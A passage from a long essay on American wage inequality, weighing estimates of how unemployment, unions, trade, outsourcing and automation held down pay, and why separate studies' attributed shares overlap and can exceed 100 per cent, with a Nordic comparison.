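Such a period began in 2021, when restaurants, shops and warehouses were trying to rehire at once. Autor, Dube and McGrew's *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) found that pay at the bottom grew so fast that it reversed around a third of the four-decade rise in the gap between the 90th and 10th pay percentiles. The London School of Economics version of the paper puts the share at about a quarter.

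Low-paid workers' real wages grew most in the states where employers had the most trouble filling jobs. The gains went mainly to people who changed employers, especially young people without a college education, many of whom moved from lower-paying to higher-paying firms. Workers like them also became more likely to leave when their pay was low, and that likelihood determines e in the formula.

Wages for waiters and shop staff rose as demand jumped and fewer people were available, which can happen without monopsony. But if employers had been competing fully beforehand, similar workers would have earned about the same everywhere, and moving to another firm would not have brought a raise. The large gains from moving are easier to explain if some firms had been underpaying people who had not looked elsewhere.

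In 2021, pay at the bottom rose faster than it had in forty years, even though employers kept using their existing technology. So automation does not set a limit on low-paid workers' wages that only more education can raise. Automation may still have been pushing those wages down, because two or three years of labour shortage can hide the effect of a force that acts over decades.

The median worker also gained far less than the lowest-paid. These figures come from Gould and Fast, with the 2019 wages worked out from their growth rates:

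| Hourly wage, in 2025 dollars | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $12.66 | $14.56 | +15.0% |
| Median | $24.07 | $25.67 | +6.6% |
| 90th percentile | $60.08 | $64.52 | +7.4% |

Median pay grew by about 1 per cent a year, faster than in most periods since 1973 but slower than productivity. Roh and Wilmers used confidential data from the federal survey of employers and found that low-wage jobs gained on shrinking middle-earning occupations, while the extra pay in union, manufacturing and public-sector jobs eroded further. Pay gaps therefore narrowed partly because middle-earning jobs weakened.

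### What was left of the gains by late 2026

Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* found that low-paid workers had kept most of their wage gains up to November 2025, although many economists had expected them to lose those gains once employers stopped competing so hard for staff. It also found that the narrowing of the wage gap looked even stronger after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and sex. According to Gould and Fast's figures, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was still narrower in 2025 than in 2019, by about 22 per cent of its growth over the previous forty years.

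But the gains had stopped growing by 2025. *Rising Inequality at the Bottom* (O'Trakoun, 2026) found that the weekly earnings of the lowest-paid tenth had been growing more slowly than the median since 2023. Their hourly wages did not lag over those two years, so shorter working weeks may explain the difference. Dube, in *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, asks whether poorer households faced higher inflation than the average statisticians use. If they did, their real gains were smaller than the table shows.

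Workers who changed jobs in 2026 still got larger raises than those who stayed. The Atlanta Federal Reserve's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) put wage growth in August at 5.0 per cent for job changers and 3.6 per cent for those who stayed. CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* (2026) reports Bank of America figures showing that job changers' raises averaged 12.5 per cent in the three months to July, the most in three years but less than during the pandemic. Most of those getting the larger raises were lower-paid hourly workers.

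Inflation cancelled out the raise for everyone else. According to Marketplace's *Wages aren't keeping up with prices. Consumers feel that pressure* (2026), by early December prices had been rising faster than wages for about six months. Gould notes in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November, but employers made a net cut of 6,000 jobs and wage growth continued to slow.

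Low unemployment usually does a lot to raise real wages. In *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Garcia and Glasner (2026) found that broad gains in real wages over the past three decades came almost entirely when unemployment stayed at 5 per cent or less for at least three years. They describe 2026 as a reminder that low unemployment is not always enough.

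### An accounting by cause

Mishel and Bivens have made the most ambitious attempt to add these causes up. Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity grew by 56 per cent and the median worker's hourly pay and benefits by 13 per cent, which leaves a gap of 43 percentage points. They used the same price index for both, so differences between consumer and output prices play no part. They then took an estimate of each cause's effect on the median wage from separate research:

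| Cause | Loss to the median wage | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment higher than necessary | 10.0% | 23% |
| Weaker unions | 7.9% | 18% |
| Globalisation | 5.6% | 13% |
| Large buyers squeezing their suppliers | 3.4% | 8% |
| Contracting out | 2.25% | 5% |
| Contracts that forbid joining a competitor | 2.25% | 5% |
| Treating employees as self-employed | 1.0% | 2% |
| Fewer salaried staff with a right to overtime pay | 0.3% | 1% |
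| Minimum wage, employer concentration, product monopolies | 0 | 0 |
| Automation and lack of skills, 1995–2017 | 0 | 0 |
| Total explained | 32.7% | 76% |

They regard the first three causes, which make up 55 per cent of the gap, as the best measured. They suggest that the remaining quarter came from causes nobody has managed to measure, such as wage theft, racial discrimination and contracts that stop employees from suing.

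The largest item is also one of the most debatable. Unemployment averaged 6.3 per cent over the period, and Mishel and Bivens assume that the government and the Federal Reserve could have kept it at 5.5. If they had assumed 5 per cent, the estimated loss would have been about 18 per cent instead of 10. In the early 1980s unemployment rose because the Federal Reserve was trying to end inflation of more than 10 per cent a year. Looser policy would have kept more people in work, but if it had also let prices rise faster than wages, as in 2026, real pay would have gained less than the calculation implies.

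Mishel and Bivens apply to the median worker a globalisation estimate made for workers without a college degree. They say it nearly matches the findings of research on the China shock, but applying that research's 0.76 per cent per $1,000 to the actual growth in Chinese imports gives only about 2.3 per cent. Trade with other low-wage countries may explain the difference, though that trade was small until the 1990s.

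Mishel and Bivens admit that some smaller items are rough guesses. For contracting out, they suppose that 15 per cent of jobs moved to contractors and paid 15 per cent less, a loss of 2.25 per cent (0.15 × 0.15). For large buyers, such as Walmart, that press suppliers for lower prices, they take the loss found in research on companies listed on the stock market and extend it to everyone.

The causes also overlap. A supplier under pressure from Walmart may close its union plant and contract out the work, and the same wage loss can then be counted under weaker unions, large buyers and contracting out. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge some double counting but think the causes they left out make up for it.

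Their arithmetic makes this harder to accept. If the median worker's pay and productivity both start at 100 in 1979, pay reached 113 in 2017 and productivity reached 156. Pay would have had to be 38 per cent higher to keep up (156 ÷ 113 = 1.38), not 43 per cent. The eight losses in the table compound to about 37 per cent, so on their own figures the measured causes explain almost the entire gap. That leaves almost nothing for wage theft, discrimination, deregulation and the other causes they believe also mattered, so several of the estimates are probably too high.

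They also put automation's effect at zero after 1995 and give no figure for 1979 to 1995, though the median wage was lower in 1995 than in 1979. They justify the zero by arguing that investment in equipment and software slowed, the mix of occupations changed slowly, and demand for graduates grew less than before. None of these rules out so-so automation, which displaces workers while adding little to output.

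### The sceptics

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no major role for weaker unions or rising market power in the growth of wage gaps between 500 groups of American workers. They attribute about half of that growth to automation.

This is a serious objection to the zero in Mishel and Bivens's table, but a weaker one to the claim that unions mattered, because unions also change pay within such groups. Two 45-year-old men with the same schooling may earn very different wages because only one has a union contract. Their pay can diverge, or fall together, without much change in how their group compares with others. The median wage, which Mishel and Bivens try to explain, depends on all these changes.

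Counts of lost union members also miss non-union employers who stop matching union pay. Fortin and colleagues found that accounting for these employers doubled the estimated effect of union decline for men.

The sceptics have a stronger case about the late 1990s, when pay rose even though unions kept shrinking and the minimum wage was still worth much less than in 1979. Mishel and Bivens can explain that rise only by low unemployment, which was at or near its lowest in a generation for most of the period.

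## Do the separate explanations add up?

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 per cent of the growth in wage gaps between groups of American workers to automation. Fortin and colleagues attribute 53 per cent of the rise in men's wage inequality to weaker unions and lower minimum wages. Mishel and Bivens attribute 76 per cent of the gap between productivity and median pay to eight causes that do not include automation. Adding these shares, which total 181 per cent, is meaningless because each is a share of something different.

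### Shares of different things

The decline of the minimum wage explains about two-thirds of the growth in inequality in the bottom half of American women's wages but, by Mishel and Bivens's estimate, none of the slow growth of the median wage. Both findings can be true because a minimum wage mostly affects people near the bottom.

In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) review many of the studies that try to explain the falling labour share. Karabarbounis and Neiman blamed cheaper machinery, and Autor and Salomons blamed technology more broadly. Glover and Short blamed an ageing workforce, because older people change employers less often and so have less chance to win higher pay. Autor and four co-authors pointed to the growing dominance of a few very productive firms that spend a small part of their revenue on wages.

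| Study | Cause | What it explains | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Automation | Wage gaps between 500 American groups | 1980–2016 | Comparing groups, plus a model of the economy | 52% of the rise |
| Fortin and colleagues | Weaker unions | Gap between high and median wages, American men | 1979–2017 | Recalculating wages as if unions had not shrunk | 37% of the rise, as Mishel and Bivens report it |
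| Fortin and colleagues | Lower minimum wage | Inequality in the bottom half of American women's wages | 1979–2017 | Recalculating wages as if the minimum had not fallen | About 67% of the rise |
| Mishel and Bivens | Unemployment, weaker unions, trade and five smaller causes | Gap between American productivity and median pay | 1979–2017 | Adding up separate estimates | 76% of the gap |
| Autor, Dorn and Hanson | Chinese imports | Average American earnings | 1990–2007 | Comparing 722 local areas | About 2.3% lower, if the local effect held nationally |
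| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Cheaper machinery | Labour share worldwide | Since 1975 | Comparing countries | About half of the fall |
| Glover and Short | Ageing workforce | American labour share | Since 1980 | Comparing industries | 59% of the fall |
| Autor and four co-authors | Dominant firms | American labour share | 1997–2012 | Comparing industries | About a third of the fall |
| Autor and Salomons | Technology | Labour share in 19 rich countries | 1970–2007 | Comparing industries across countries | A fall of about 7 points |

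The last four rows are the least relevant to ordinary pay. By the Economic Policy Institute's figures, the falling labour share accounts for only about a tenth of the gap between productivity and median compensation, so fully explaining that fall would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

Estimates for a single cause also vary with the period and the question. *The Effect of Unions on the Distribution of Wages* attributes a fifth of the growth in the variance of men's wages between 1973 and 1987 to changes in unionisation. Card, Lemieux and Riddell (2018), in *Unions and Wage Inequality*, found that unions in the United States and Canada now reduce economy-wide wage inequality by less than 10 per cent. This figure measures how much unions still narrow pay gaps, so it does not contradict the 37 per cent in the table, which measures how much their decline widened them. Only a tenth of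 American employees are in unions, so a small remaining effect is to be expected.

### Why shares can exceed 100 per cent

Shares can add up to more than 100 per cent even when every study explains the same outcome. Suppose a factory's welders earn $20 an hour. The company might buy a robot, and the welders' union might be strong or weak. If the union is strong, its contract guarantees any welder replaced by a robot another job at the same pay. If there is no robot, the company cannot cut pay even when the union is weak, because it needs the welders. Pay falls by 10 per cent only if both things happen:

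| Welders' hourly pay | Strong union | Weak union |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | $20 | $20 |
| Robot | $20 | $18 |

An economist who studies automation finds that the welders would earn $20 without the robot, and one who studies unions finds that they would earn $20 if the union were still strong. The first therefore attributes all of the loss to the robot, and the second attributes all of it to the union's decline. Both are right, even though the shares add up to 200 per cent.

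Adding the causes one at a time makes their shares total 100 per cent, but the shares depend on the order. Starting from the top left and adding the robot first, the robot explains none of the $2 loss and the weak union explains all of it. Adding the weak union first reverses that. Averaging the two orders gives each cause 50 per cent, but this would mislead anyone choosing a policy, because restoring the union would bring back the whole $2.

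The separate explanations can also add up to less than the total loss. Suppose a furniture worker's job went to China but would otherwise have gone to a machine. Removing only the imports or only the machine would not have saved the job, so neither cause explains any of the loss by itself, though together they explain all of it. This may be why a study that holds other causes fixed finds a small effect for the one it measures.

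Shares also exceed 100 per cent when something else pushed wages up. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation lowered the real wages of men without a college degree by 8.0 per cent, while their actual wages fell by 6.5 per cent. Automation therefore explains 123 per cent of the fall, and everything else explains minus 23 per cent. In a more extreme case, Mishel and Bivens estimate that the falling minimum wage lowered the 10th-percentile wage by 16.7 per cent and excessive unemployment lowered it by 11.6 per cent, but that wage fell by only 2.1 per cent between 1979 and 2017. The minimum wage alone then explains about 800 per cent of the fall. The percentages become absurd because the net change is close to zero, although the estimated losses could still be correct. It is therefore usually better to measure a cause's effect in dollars an hour than as a share of the change.

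### The labour share, explained several times over

Grossman and Oberfield's search for recent work that mentioned both "labor share" and "decline" returned more than 12,000 books, articles and papers. They found that the proposed explanations easily add up to three or four times the actual fall in labour's share of income. In the table, ageing and dominant firms alone account for about 92 per cent of the American decline, though over different periods, which leaves almost none of it to be explained by automation, imports or weaker unions.

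They give two main reasons. One is that many studies measure different consequences of the same underlying change. Suppose computing gets cheaper. Firms replace some clerks with software, and the largest firms gain most because they can spread the cost of a new system over more sales. These firms take customers from smaller rivals, and with fewer rivals they can charge higher prices. One economist attributes the lower labour share to software, another to dominant firms and a third to high profit margins, so adding up the three results counts the same fall three times. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power might well both be responsible.

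The other reason is selective research. Economists trying to explain the fall in the labour share probably looked for forces that lower it and dropped ideas that predicted a rise. As with the minimum wage, the downward forces could then add up to far more than the net fall even if no single study is wrong.

Grossman and Oberfield also doubt some of the individual estimates, for much the same reason that comparing Ashby and Milton could not reveal the national effect of robots. Suppose new technology makes workers more productive in some industries than in others. If firms cannot easily replace people with machines, the labour share falls in the industries that gain most, because wages depend on the whole economy and have not yet caught up. As productivity rises everywhere, wages rise too, and the national labour share can return to where it started. A comparison of industries would show the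 initial fall but not this national recovery.

They apply this to Autor and Salomons's estimate. Across industries, an extra 1 per cent of productivity growth went with a labour share about 0.58 per cent lower. Technology that had no lasting effect on the national labour share would produce a figure of

(ease of substitution − 1) ÷ labour share = (0.65 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = −0.54

where ease of substitution measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when their relative cost changes. This is so close to the observed figure that the 7-point fall in the table could be largely an artefact of comparing industries. The conclusion depends on the 0.65, which economists find very hard to measure. At 0.8 the formula gives −0.31, and the two figures would no longer match.

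Economists disagree on how far the labour share has fallen. When Grossman and Oberfield wrote, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series had dropped by about 8 percentage points from its 1950s peak. Elsby and colleagues, whom they cite, attributed about a third of the apparent fall to the way the Bureau estimates the earnings of the self-employed. If the true fall is smaller, the separate explanations, added together, would exceed it by even more.

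### How the causes act on one another

The welders' case is invented, but there is good reason to think the causes of low pay affect one another. Firms gain most by automating jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, so a high negotiated wage can lead a firm to automate sooner. An employer with the power to hold pay down may also automate too much. For the nursing home, a 21st assistant on $20.25 an hour would cost $25.25 an hour once everyone else's raise is counted. If a machine could do the work for $23 an hour, the home would buy it, even though a person was willing to do the job for less. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that employers' power has this effect, though they did not measure it.

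Studies are most likely to count the same loss twice when workers lose a wage premium. Suppose a steelworker earned $30 an hour under a union contract in 1980 and could have earned $20 elsewhere. Imports cut the mill's sales, it replaces some of its workers with new equipment, and he ends up in the $20 job. Separate studies of automation, trade and unions could each count his $10 loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about a fifth of the relative wage losses of groups exposed to automation to lost premiums. They cite a 1995 study in which Borjas and Ramey estimated that trade widened the pay gap between graduates and other workers by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent from 1976 to 1990, with lost premiums making up 15 to 33 per cent of the effect. If these figures are about right, lost union premiums could account for a noticeable part of the estimated damage from automation and from trade, but not most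 of it.

Technology and trade can also weaken unions directly. Grossman and Oberfield summarise several ways this might happen. When technology raises the pay that skilled workers could get elsewhere, they have less reason to stay in a union with unskilled colleagues. If a plant needs fewer unskilled workers, organising them may not be worth the expense for a union. Schmitz found that foreign competition weakened the unions in American iron ore mining, after which the mines changed their working practices. Union decline can also speed up automation, if the union had been blocking new machines.

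If Mishel and Bivens are right that automation and globalisation caused less than a fifth of the decline in private-sector bargaining, then at most about 1.6 points of the 7.9 per cent wage loss they attribute to weaker unions should be attributed to technology and trade instead.

The best evidence for any of these links concerns contracting out. *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2025) studies the spread of broadband internet in France. Broadband reached firms at different times, between 1999 and 2007 according to Banque de France's *Technological change and outsourcing*, which made it possible to compare firms before and after they could connect. The study uses records that link workers to their employers, which also show where workers went.

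Firms connected to broadband spent more on outside contractors and employed a narrower range of occupations themselves. Jobs outside a firm's main business, such as cleaning in a factory, became more concentrated in specialist contractors. The work went to other firms in France, not abroad, according to Bocconi University's account of the research. After being outsourced, workers in high-skill occupations were paid more and those in low-skill occupations were paid less. In a 2020 version, Bergeaud and colleagues also found that broadband raised firms' productivity and their demand for skilled workers relative to others.

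Broadband probably made it easier for firms to order, schedule and check work done by someone else's staff. It did none of the cleaners' work, but they lost pay, as they might have if a machine had taken some of their tasks. Measures of automation based on robots or task displacement would largely miss this loss, and a study of outsourcing would attribute it to management decisions. Mishel and Bivens, for instance, attribute a loss of 2.25 per cent of the median wage to contracting out and none to automation. If technology like broadband had caused a third of the growth in American contracting out, 0.75 points of that loss would be due to both causes. The French study shows that the share is probably above zero, but it gives no basis for choosing a third over any other figure.

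### Similar technology, different wages

Comparing countries is another way to separate the effects of technology from those of bargaining. If technology alone determined wage inequality, rich countries using similar machines and software should have similar wage gaps. *Income Equality in the Nordic Countries* (Mogstad, Salvanes and Torsvik, 2025) compares Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden with Britain and the United States.

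Output per hour in 2019, adjusted for price differences, was $72 in the United States, $74 in Denmark and $71 in Sweden, so the Danes and Swedes were evidently not short of productive technology. Norway's was $83, but oil and gas inflate it. Income was much more evenly spread in the Nordic countries, though. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. NBER's *Wage Compression Drives Nordic Income Equality* reports a coefficient of 0.27 for Nordic income after taxes and benefits, against 0.36 in Britain and 0.39 in the United States.

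Mogstad and colleagues found that most of the difference was already present before taxes and benefits, and that the largest part came from hourly pay rather than hours worked. The smaller pay gap between men and women, which gets much of the public attention, explained less than 2 per cent of the difference in hourly wage inequality between the Nordic countries and the United States. Education and skills were distributed about as unevenly in all six countries. The main difference was how much extra employers paid for them, which was twice as much in Britain and the United States as in the Nordic countries.

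They think the likely reason is the way Nordic countries set wages. Unions and employers' associations first agree on minimum or basic pay for a whole industry, and individual firms then negotiate on top of that. Manufacturing usually settles first, and other industries follow its raise. A cleaner's pay therefore keeps up with a factory worker's even if cleaning has become no more productive.

This is a careful comparison, but bargaining is far from the only thing that differs:

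| | Nordic average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.4m | 328m |
| Share of jobs in the public sector | 28% | 16% |
| Hours per worker per year | 1,446 | 1,742 |
| People who say most others can be trusted | 68% | 37% |

The Nordic countries also have higher taxes, subsidised childcare and free universities. Mogstad and colleagues reviewed research on childcare, education and health policy and found that these policies had only modest effects on inequality in skills and earnings. That rules out some alternatives to the bargaining explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly, because no country has changed only its bargaining system. Another factor, such as high trust, might make it easier both to bargain nationally and to accept small pay gaps.

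Jacobin's *The Nordics Have Low Inequality Mostly Because of Welfare* (2025) disputes the conclusion. It attributes most of the difference in economic inequality to the welfare state, because reducing inequality requires getting money to people who don't work. This is a serious objection to an account of household incomes, but it matters less for an account of wages, which covers only people with jobs.

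The Nordic comparison also covers the spread of wages, not their growth since the 1970s, and American unions never set pay for the whole economy as Nordic unions did. In 1980 only about a quarter of American workers belonged to a union, and there was little coordination between industries. The Nordic figures therefore cannot confirm the estimate that weaker unions cost the median American 7.9 per cent. Card, Lemieux and Riddell (2003), in *Unionization and Wage Inequality*, made a more useful comparison, using similar survey data for the United States, Britain and Canada, which are more alike. They found that differences in unionisation explained a sizable share of the differences in men's wage inequality, but that unions had little effect on inequality among women.

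Nordic bargaining may also have encouraged automation. Paying cleaners and packers more gives firms a reason to replace them, and paying engineers less makes new technology cheaper to develop. Mogstad and colleagues describe this argument and the suggestion that generous unemployment benefits make workers less likely to resist new machines. If both are right, Nordic workers have been like the welders with a robot and a strong union, whose pay stayed at $20. Some economists reply that the Nordic countries can keep pay gaps small only because more unequal countries do much of the inventing. Mogstad and colleagues think the research so far cannot settle the argument, because most of it is correlational.
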